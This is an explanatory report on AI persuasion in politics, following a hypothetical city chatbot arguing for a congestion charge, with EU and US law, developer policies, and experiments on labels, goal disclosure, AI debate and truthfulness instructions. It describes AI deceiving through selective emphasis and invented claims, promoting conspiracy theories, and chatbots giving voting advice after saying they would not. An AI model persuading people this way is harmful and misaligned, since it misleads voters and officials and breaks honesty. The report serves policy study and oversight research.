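Poor detection is harder to assess. OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and the most convincing ones may be the hardest to catch. Tadepalli also doubts that anyone has seen a bot change someone's mind online. This is not strong evidence, because people typically recognise AI text about as well as they would by guessing, according to the research that Suvanto and colleagues review. Someone persuaded by a good AI-written post would probably not realise that a bot had written it. Still, hidden persuasion on a large scale should leave some trace in opinion polls or voting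 results, and nobody has yet shown one.

Linch is closer to the sceptics. He counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and by that broad definition he rates current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and notes that the canvassers in the donation study were competing over fractions of a pound. He also acknowledges that tests lag behind the newest models, and that practical and ethical limits keep researchers from trying everything a real manipulator would.

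### From the campaign to the office

An AI that advises an official doesn't have to persuade him to engage, which is where most campaigns fail. Kristersson starts the conversation himself, whereas a campaign has to hope that a voter will answer its text. He asks about the subject he is working on while he is making a decision, and no opponent is in the chat to reply. In a divided cabinet, changing one person's mind can be enough to change the decision, whereas 68 changed minds were too few to notice among 100,000 voters.

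Tadepalli limits his claim to political messages and social media, and mentions that an AI that controls a platform could manipulate what it recommends. An AI adviser that chooses which options go in a briefing is in a somewhat similar position. We can therefore infer little from the failure of a text-message campaign about the politician in the forum essay, who trusts her AI because it has been right for years.

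In the cases from parliaments and agencies, officials used AI to write and, in the grants case, to justify what they already wanted. None of the cases shows an AI persuading an official to adopt a policy, so they do not establish that officials are easy to persuade. People who ask for a second opinion usually have a view already. The cases do show that some officials will adopt an AI's reasons with little checking, which is one of the conditions such persuasion would need.

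A parliament could find out more by giving its members an AI assistant and randomly varying a small detail, such as whether a parking levy comes first in a list of three options. If members proposed more parking levies when the levy was listed first, the order would have influenced policy, whether or not anyone had noticed. The members would have to agree to take part, or the parliament would repeat the Zurich researchers' mistake of experimenting on people without their consent. Knowing about the experiment might make members warier, but people in the American election experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and some of them still changed their minds.

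## What laws and company rules require

People in the American election experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and laws in several places now require at least that people be told this. Few of these laws limit what an AI may say after that disclosure. Whether any of them would restrict the city's AI depends on where the city is, whom the AI addresses and whether the charge goes to a council vote or a referendum.

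### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation since 2 February 2025 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The first proposal covered only "subliminal techniques", but the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* divide the ban into four conditions, and a breach must meet them all:

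1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

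The city meets the first condition by using the AI, and the company meets it by supplying the AI. The invented survey of neighbours would probably meet the second, since the guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, so nobody has to intend the deception. The guidelines recognise that an AI may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because training on human feedback rewards it for doing so. They are more lenient about falsehoods that a model produces by accident if the supplier has warned users and added safeguards, but not when the system is used in a sensitive context, such as elections.

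The second condition could also cover influence that involves no false statement. The guidelines list "misdirection" among subliminal techniques, meaning drawing attention to one thing so that people fail to notice another. A briefing that printed the charge's benefits in bold and left the ring-road figure to an appendix might qualify, though a lawyer for the city would argue that every document has to put something first. The phone app that waits until a commuter is tired could also count as manipulative. The separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) would not protect her, because it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

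The third condition is met if the technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the group it targets. An authority need not prove that anyone changed their vote. If an AI personalises its messages so much that no average member exists, the authority may look at particular people instead.

A case against the city would probably fail on the fourth condition, significant harm. The guidelines name physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention that broader harm to society may compound these. Losing an honest vote is therefore unlikely to count as significant harm by itself. A commuter who drove into the centre on 230 days a year would lose $1,840 to the charge, but many of her neighbours would be better off. An authority would have to decide whether the charge was harmful before it could rule on the legality of the campaign.

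In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban thus depends on outcome harm, and process harm alone does not trigger it. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. They place it outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Someone who accepts the autonomy argument would object to that chatbot unless its users had agreed to the method. By the guidelines' reasoning, the law might also permit a lie that won support for a charge that saved lives.

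Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how heavily to fine its own public bodies, so the supplier might face a fine for a campaign that the city ordered, while the city faces none. Any resident can complain to the national authority. The guidelines say that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because its penalties are so severe. The guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

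The guidelines describe good persuasion as explaining the system's objectives and how it works, giving relevant and accurate information, and helping people evaluate that information for themselves. The ring-road sentence falls short of this standard because the resident did not get the figure most relevant to her. But that is an offence only if the four conditions hold.

### What the city has to disclose

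Article 50 of the same Act requires much less but applies much more often. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* counts four obligations in it, and one system can trigger several of them. The most obviously relevant one requires suppliers to design AI that talks to people so that they know it is an AI, unless this is already clear. Suppliers must also mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to produce deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made them. The remaining obligation concerns systems that read emotions or categorise people by their physical characteristics.

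These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed other parts of the Act, but it did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The law did give suppliers whose systems were already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, states that this extension does not cover chatbots' duty to identify themselves. The European Commission has published guidelines to help suppliers comply, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI content, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

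A resident who opens the city's chat window must therefore be told that she is talking to an AI, but no one has to tell her that the mayor has instructed it to win her support. The duty to label public-interest text also has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for. If an official checks a leaflet and the city publishes it under its own name, the leaflet needs no visible label even if the AI wrote every word. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Under the guidelines on Article 5, a labelled chatbot can still break the ban on manipulation.

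Disclosure helps even less with AI editing. Someone who asks a writing tool to polish her letter to the council already knows that it is an AI, but not that it may shift her opinion. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports that Tsirtsis and colleagues found that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, directly addresses such influence.

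### When the charge goes to a referendum

The rules become stricter if residents vote on the charge themselves. The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk. These are legal, but their suppliers must manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, and allow for human oversight. One high-risk category covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission's *Recital 62* warns of undue outside interference with the right to vote and damage to democracy and the rule of law. A vote among the eleven councillors is neither an election nor a referendum, so an AI built to sway them falls outside the category.

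*Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, reviews the Commission's draft guidance on this category. Under the draft, someone must intend the system to influence voters, and voters must be directly exposed to its output. Nobody has to show that it worked. The draft includes chatbots built for political actors to persuade voters to support a candidate or a policy, whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs them. The city's AI would fit this description if the city set it to argue for a yes vote.

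The city could not avoid the classification by adding a human supervisor, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It would also struggle to avoid it by splitting the work among several smaller systems, with one choosing the arguments and another delivering them, because the draft treats components with a joint high-risk purpose as a single system.

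But the draft excludes tools that generate campaign material, on the ground that voters are not directly exposed to them. The high-risk rules apply if the AI tells a resident that the charge will cut traffic by 15 per cent, but probably not if it writes the same sentence for a leaflet that an official prints. This distinction makes some sense because the official can correct the leaflet before anyone reads it, and opponents can answer it in public. Still, an official in a hurry may not correct it, and El-Sayed and colleagues would count both cases as AI persuasion.

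The draft excludes general-purpose chatbots from the high-risk category if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as refusing to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the implication that a chatbot without such safeguards could be high-risk, but complains that the draft does not state this prominently or say which safeguards would be enough. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

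These rules will not protect a resident who votes soon, because the Omnibus moved the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They would not yet apply to a city that held its referendum in the spring of 2027. Some systems may have longer to comply. datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives 2 August 2030 as the date by which systems intended for public authorities must comply in any event.

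The table applies the AI Act to four things the city's AI might do. Some of the verdicts are debatable.

| What the AI does | Ban on manipulation | Disclosure duties | High-risk rules from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes councillors a true but one-sided briefing | Unlikely to apply | Machine-readable marking | No |
| Answers residents' questions before a council vote | Only if it manipulates them and significant harm is likely | Must identify itself as an AI | No |
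| Urges residents to vote yes in a referendum | Only if it manipulates them and significant harm is likely | Must identify itself as an AI | Yes |
| Drafts a referendum leaflet that staff check and publish | Only if it manipulates readers and significant harm is likely | Machine-readable marking, but no visible label | Probably not |

### Political advertising and advice on how to vote

The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to requiring an AI to reveal its purpose. It covers messages designed to influence a legislative or regulatory process, as well as those about elections and referendums, so it could apply to a campaign aimed at a council vote, which the high-risk rules do not cover. A political advertisement must say that it is one, who is paying for it and which vote or law it concerns. Official information from a public authority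 is exempt unless the authority designed it to influence the result. Fines can reach 6 per cent of annual income, budget or turnover.

A bus shelter or website advertisement for the charge would probably have to carry this notice. It is less clear whether the AI's private answer to a resident's question counts as an advertisement, since legislators wrote the definition mainly for published and distributed messages.

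The regulation also restricts tailoring. According to the summary in the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, online political advertisers may target people only with personal data that those people have supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to let them use. They may not build profiles from especially sensitive data, such as health data. So the city could not use its records of who drives and who cycles to send each group a different online advertisement for the charge, unless the residents had agreed. Advertisers must also disclose whether they used AI in the targeting.

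*Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that major online platforms responded to these requirements by refusing all political advertisements in the EU. This hurts small campaigns as well as large ones. The mayor can still reach residents through the city's own website and chatbot, while a tenants' association that opposes the charge may have no other cheap way to reach them.

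Brazil has gone further than the EU by banning chatbots from giving voting advice. Its Superior Electoral Tribunal, the court that runs the country's elections, issued the ban in March 2026. An AI that told Brazilian residents to vote for a charge would presumably break such a ban, but one that only praised the charge might not.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots give voters poor advice. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. In a later study of municipal elections, it found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because models have less information about local politics. They might have just as little information about a local traffic scheme.

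Erikson nevertheless thinks Brazil's ban goes too far, because a chatbot can explain politics to people who would never read a manifesto. She would rather companies adopt written policies on voting advice and have independent auditors check both the policies and the advice. An audit could catch a model that favours certain parties across thousands of conversations. It would help less with an AI instructed to argue for one policy, because the bias is deliberate and the auditor would first have to decide whether it was wrong.

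### Bots, lobbyists and government purchases in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so the rules depend largely on the state. California's bot-disclosure law, passed in 2018, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them, if the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. Someone who discloses that they are using a bot does not break this law.

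If the city were in California and held a referendum, an AI that posed as a local mother in favour of the charge would break this law. This law would not stop it from doing the same in a public consultation before a council vote, because a consultation is neither a sale nor an election. For the same reason, the law would not have covered the University of Zurich's invented identities on Reddit. The law sets no fine of its own. Enforcement relies largely on the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The bot law lists governments among the persons it covers, but California's courts have held that public bodies cannot be sued under the unfair competition law.

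Utah's 2024 law and Maine's 2025 law are narrower still. They require businesses to tell consumers in certain situations that they are dealing with an AI. Neither would apply to a city explaining a charge, because that is not a commercial transaction. Many states have also passed laws against deepfakes of candidates, but these would not cover a chatbot that argues for a road charge under its own name, since it is not imitating anyone. Such laws are also open to constitutional challenge, because American courts strongly protect political speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws on election deepfakes.

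Lobbying laws require advocates to say whom they represent, so they seem better suited to an AI that tries to influence officials. But the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual. That individual must be paid by a client, make more than one contact with officials and, over three months, spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying.

Suppose a company that sells toll cameras employs three full-time lobbyists to promote a national bill on road pricing. The company must register and report what it spends. If it replaces them with an AI that writes to every member of Congress, and one manager spends four hours of a 40-hour week checking the letters, that 10 per cent is too little for the manager to count as a lobbyist. The AI does not count either, because it is not an individual. On a literal reading of the law, the company could send far more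 letters than before and no longer have to register. Congress could fix this by basing registration on money spent or contacts made, whether by a person or an AI.

Even that would not affect the city, because the Act covers contacts with federal officials, not councillors, and exempts public officials who are doing their jobs. The exemption is sensible because a transport department would get little done if it had to register as a lobbyist before advising its own council. But it also means that the AI's briefing would count as ordinary government work under lobbying law, even if the mayor had designed it to win the vote.

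A July 2025 executive order also requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It allows a model to express partisan judgements if the user prompts them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system. The order does not bind cities, and it would not stop a federal agency from using a neutral model as an advocate. When the Department of Transportation asks Gemini to justify a rule, for example, the department has prompted the slant itself.

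The order's critics say it contradicts itself, since it demands neutrality but singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports both of the order's requirements and favours refining them and making them law, although it considers current methods of measuring such qualities insufficient. It also proposes that the government keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records. Courts could then see what officials had asked an AI, as the court in the grants case could.

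### What developers promise

The company that made the model behind the city's AI also has duties. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. The code names four such risks. One is harmful manipulation, which it describes as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

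Unlike the high-risk rules, this definition is not limited to elections, and it comes close to describing a national politician misled by her AI. But it concerns what a model could do across all its uses, so a developer that had assessed the model properly would not have to examine one city's traffic campaign. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duty is mandatory, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

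The same three signatories have taken different approaches in their own rules. OpenAI used to track persuasion as a dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the risks it tests for before releasing a model. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and said it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

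OpenAI's reasoning has some force, because its revised framework concentrates on severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, while persuasion usually works slowly and often fades. A persuasive model may also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, which makes it hard to set a single limit on capability. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy specialist, also stressed context but objected in Fortune that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. A further objection is that investigations find misuse only after it has begun, and if an adviser acquired its slant in training, there is no misuse to investigate.

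OpenAI's behaviour rules are in its Model Spec. The February 2025 version barred the assistant from ever steering users to pursue its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. It allowed political content for a general audience but not content that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. These rules would forbid an AI from favouring the charge for its own reasons. They are less clear about an AI that favours the charge because the mayor told it to, since the agenda is then hers.

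OpenAI's usage policies, which bind customers and not the model, might still stop the mayor. The October 2025 version prohibited using the company's services for political campaigning or lobbying. A city could presumably use them to answer residents' questions, but probably not to win a referendum. The only penalty would be losing access, and the mayor could then switch to an open-weight model that no company supervises.

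In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the category, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model needs extra protection. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. This commits the company to looking for the capability, which OpenAI's framework no longer does. But the threshold is so high that the framework would not require any protection against an AI that swung one city's referendum on a road charge, because the harm would fall far short of severe.

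Anthropic's constitution, its published principles for its Claude models, says the most about how Claude may persuade people. The January 2026 version told Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also told Claude not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, which describes the ring-road sentence almost exactly. It treated influence as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it or if the person being influenced would be upset to learn of it, a test close to the publicity principle.

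These honesty rules apply only to Claude's sincere assertions, which do not include a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. The mayor could therefore ask for the best one-sided case for the charge and send it to the council herself. Anthropic had also relaxed its rules for customers in 2025, when it replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. Anthropic said the old ban blocked legitimate work, such as research and teaching about politics. OpenAI's ban is easier to apply, because a reviewer can recognise campaigning more readily than deception, but Anthropic's is less of an obstacle to a tenants' association that wants help with an honest leaflet.

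Company rules also don't guarantee how models behave. Erikson found that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate. Companies write these rules, judge whether they have kept them and can change them at short notice, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2025. A resident misled by a model that broke its developer's rules would have no obvious right to complain to anyone outside the company.

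### A true but selective case from the city itself

Suppose the city avoids everything these rules most clearly forbid. Its AI begins each conversation with "I am the city's AI assistant, and the mayor supports the congestion charge." It never states a falsehood, uses no personal data and argues only for a council vote. But it tells every resident about the 15 per cent fall in traffic in the centre and mentions the 8 per cent rise on the ring road only if asked.

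In the EU, this AI has identified itself, the high-risk rules do not apply to it, and significant harm would be hard to prove. If its answers count as political advertising, the city must add a notice saying who is behind them, though the AI has already disclosed most of this. It has not misled anyone about its identity, which California law can prohibit. Lobbying law does not cover it because it works for a public body. OpenAI's terms might forbid its advocacy if the company regarded it as campaigning. Its selective emphasis would conflict with Anthropic's constitution, but only Anthropic could act on that.

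A shop would have less freedom than a city. Under EU consumer law, a trader can break the law by leaving out information that a customer needs. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Court of Justice has found even accurate information misleading when its presentation distorts the customer's decision. A practice can also break consumer law without causing significant harm. A shoe shop could be fined if its AI hid a relevant drawback, but this law does not apply to a city persuading its residents. That is backwards if residents have a stronger right to a truthful account from their government than from a shop.

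Some older rules about public money partly fill this gap. In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a public agency may not spend public funds on campaigning for a ballot measure without clear authority, though it may present the relevant facts fairly. Officials who fail to take due care can be personally liable. In England, a 2011 government code on council publicity goes beyond referendums. Under it, councils should not spend public money on publicity meant mainly to persuade people to hold a particular view on a question of policy. Neither rule mentions AI, but both apply to chatbots as much as to leaflets. They are harder to enforce against chatbots because the conversations are private.

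There are reasons not to forbid selective argument more generally. Voters elect mayors partly to argue for policies, and a mayor who had to give equal space to every objection could hardly lead. Someone would also have to decide which omissions matter, and a regulator appointed by one politician might judge an opponent's omissions more harshly than an ally's. These objections are much weaker against a duty to keep records. A city could publish its AI's instructions, the full forecast and a sample of conversations with the names removed. The AI could then keep arguing for the charge, while a resident of the ring road or a journalist could find out what the AI had been told to leave out.

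## Tests of safeguards

Publishing the AI's instructions protects residents only if seeing those instructions changes how people respond to its arguments. Researchers have recently tested this and several other safeguards. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) consider four responses to persuasive AI: prohibiting it, making it identify itself, making it truthful, and giving people legal remedies. They conclude that none is completely effective. El-Sayed and colleagues add measures for developers, such as testing models for manipulation and training them to avoid it.

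A complete ban on persuasive AI would prevent the harm if everyone obeyed it, but Burtell and Woodside expect that it would either cover a large share of all AI or leave many loopholes, because almost anything can persuade someone. It would also be hard to enforce against foreign operators and people who run open-weight models. Restricting powerful systems to a few trusted governments and companies would not help when the government is the one persuading. A council could ban its own departments from using AI to argue for proposals, but officials could probably get round this by asking the AI for a "summary" that favours a proposal.

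### Labels that identify an AI

Labels telling people that an AI wrote a text are meant to make them more cautious. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024 in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and each participant read one message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

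The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The AI label changed this increase by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and by one point compared with the human label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Disbelief in the label cannot explain the result, because 94.6 per cent of the people who saw it believed it. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

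Gallegos and colleagues suggest that evidence and logic may persuade people regardless of who supplies them, and that an AI label might do more to weaken a more personal message. A forecast of 15 per cent less traffic is no less plausible because an AI wrote it, but a moving account of life on a polluted street loses its point if an AI wrote it, because the AI has not lived there. Few people also had strong views about the four policies, so the experiment does not show how labels work on a subject that already divides a city.

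### Disclosing the goal

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure during conversations in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to identify chatbots took effect. A chatbot discussed one of 60 policy issues with each of 1,500 British adults. The researchers chose these issues because AI had been persuasive on them in an earlier study. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, and only the on-screen notice varied.

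Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. People seem to have known this without the notice, since at least 98 per cent of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Nearly a third of the people who saw no notice remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the same notice with more information. It disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim, named the position it was promoting, and quoted the instructions. A banner repeated the warning throughout the conversation. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. People found the conversation more manipulative and thought of more counterarguments. They also had a lower opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for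 it.

Half of the effect survived a very blunt warning, and a gentler one might reduce it less. The researchers tested the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the aim only in combination, so they cannot say which part mattered. If an AI opens by saying "the mayor supports the congestion charge", it discloses much less than this notice did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices, and that a notice depends on what the operator chooses to report. The mayor would have good reason to word hers vaguely, because an honest one could lose her votes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue for making such disclosures binding and open to audit.

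The experiment did not measure whether the notice left people with more accurate beliefs. The estimated effect of the chatbot fell on all 60 issues, so the notice may have weakened good arguments along with bad ones. A notice could also make an honest AI less persuasive when it shows households how much they would gain or lose, much as ChatGPT's corrections were less persuasive to people who had heard it was biased against their party.

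A label can help to hold people responsible even if it does not reduce persuasion. If members of parliament labelled their AI-written motions, researchers could count them without a detector that raises false alarms. A journalist who found a misleading leaflet labelled as AI-written would know to ask who had instructed the AI. With labels, users of the Reddit forum could have decided whether to tell software about their painful experiences. The city could also disclose more than the AI's identity and goal, as the table shows.

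| What the city discloses | How it could help | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this | People can trace AI text or avoid it | No reduction in persuasion in either experiment | People already know, or someone removes the label |
| Who runs the AI | People know whom to question and blame | Not tested separately | The mayor works through a friendly campaign group |
| What the AI is trying to achieve | People can discount its arguments | Roughly halved persuasion, as part of a package | The notice is false, vague or too familiar |
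| Which options the AI rejected | People can ask about what is missing | Untested | The list contains only bad alternatives |

In their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Describing the operator in these general terms did not prevent large shifts in opinion, although naming a company that people distrust might have more effect.

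Having the AI list the options it rejected would most directly address a briefing that leaves out the parking levy. But El-Sayed and colleagues describe a decoy effect, in which adding a third option makes one of the others more attractive. If the AI lists a $30 charge among its rejected options, an $8 charge may look moderate. The city would do better to let opponents of the charge add options to the list.

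### Two AIs on opposite sides

A resident who reads a warning still has to find the flaw in the AI's argument herself, but a second AI could point it out. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

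Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Before and after hearing from GPT-4o, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants could question the AI in both kinds of session.

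*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and less familiar questions on science and technology topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Its five experiments had 507 human participants in all. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer in the main comparisons.

| | Two opposing AIs: before → after | One AI: before → after |
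|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions with a single AI adviser, the judge began with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one. Only 49 per cent of these judgements were still right at the end. The AI was more effective when it argued for the right answer, correcting 75 per cent of judgements that began wrong.

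Debate helped Carro and colleagues' judges only modestly, and they ended up slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related questions the AIs had not debated, but that improvement could easily be due to chance. All the questions had correct answers, so debate might help councillors judge a traffic forecast but not the moral question of who should breathe the dirtier air.

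The second AI also needs information to argue from. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments reports that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Without that extra information, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer on their own. An AI that opposed the charge would therefore need access to the traffic model, or it might never find the ring-road figure.

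Debate worked less reliably when another AI judged it. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

### The better case and the weaker model

Rahman's and Carro's teams each had the same model argue both sides. In a real dispute, the mayor might use an expensive AI while a tenants' association uses a free one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger cases. None of these debate experiments gave the better case to the weaker model, so the evidence is indirect.

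Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closest by giving one side a rhetorical advantage. They wrote AI debates about detective stories with known solutions, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side exploited the reader's first impressions, used fallacies, put its case in jargon or argued at greater length. Both sides had the same evidence and could not invent facts.

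Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for correctly naming the culprit. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong. The plausible range is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the study was too small to show which tricks worked. The study also used only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen trick might have a smaller effect.

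If tricks had as much effect on the judges in Carro and colleagues' study, the judges' accuracy after debate would fall from 57.6 to 49 per cent when only the wrong side used tricks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a modest rhetorical advantage could cancel the benefit of hearing both sides.

A live opponent may limit that advantage. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written debates. The AI won 51.2 per cent of them. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and how convincing it was. This was much closer than the contest between newer models and elite debaters in one-to-one conversations, where nobody answered the AI's claims. The models and measures also differed,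 so the opponent may not explain the closer result.

The city could make the contest fairer by giving both sides the same model, the same data and a strict word limit. The word limit might matter most, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. But residents would have to read both sides, and those in a hurry might read only the side they already agreed with.

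The backers of a proposal can also stage opposition to it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched one AI try to persuade another. They rated the persuader as more persuasive when the second AI gave in than when it held out. A mayor proposing a charge could exploit this by supplying an opposing AI that raises a few objections and then accepts the charge. To prevent this, people who actually oppose the charge should choose and instruct the opposing AI.

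A debate between two opposing sides can also leave out a third option. If one AI argues for the charge and the other for doing nothing, neither has a reason to mention the parking levy. Judges should at least be free to reject both positions. The instructions to the AI judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) allow this, and in one debate about a programming problem, the judge marked both answers incorrect.

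### Requiring the truth

Burtell and Woodside distinguish a narrow truthfulness rule from a broad one. The narrow rule forbids an AI to state falsehoods it could have recognised as probably false. The broad rule also forbids misleading people with true statements. The invented survey breaks both rules, while the ring-road sentence breaks only the broad one. Burtell and Woodside consider the broad rule more desirable but harder to put into practice.

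Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a simple truthfulness instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The table compares belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in that experiment and in two that lacked the instruction.

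| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction removed most of the AI's power to promote conspiracy theories and little, if any, of its power to debunk them. This selective effect is a better result than disclosure achieved, but the same instruction would probably do less in a policy debate. The researchers' fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false, so an honest advocate would have few good arguments for them. A mediocre congestion charge, by contrast, has plenty of true facts in its favour, and an AI could obey the instruction while presenting only those.

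The instruction is also easy to remove, because the city writes the instructions for its own AI. A mayor who wanted the invented survey could delete the line about accuracy. Developers could train truthfulness into the model instead, but Burtell and Woodside warn that this might encourage self-deception. If training penalises a model for saying what it believes is false but rewards it for winning support, the model could become too optimistic about the charge, which would let it make persuasive false claims without being penalised.

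Checking claims afterwards does not rely on the AI's good faith. Costello and colleagues told people who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation then corrected the false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended lower than it had started. But those people received a personal correction immediately. A newspaper's fact-check the following week would not reach many of the residents who had heard the claim, especially if the AI had made it in private.

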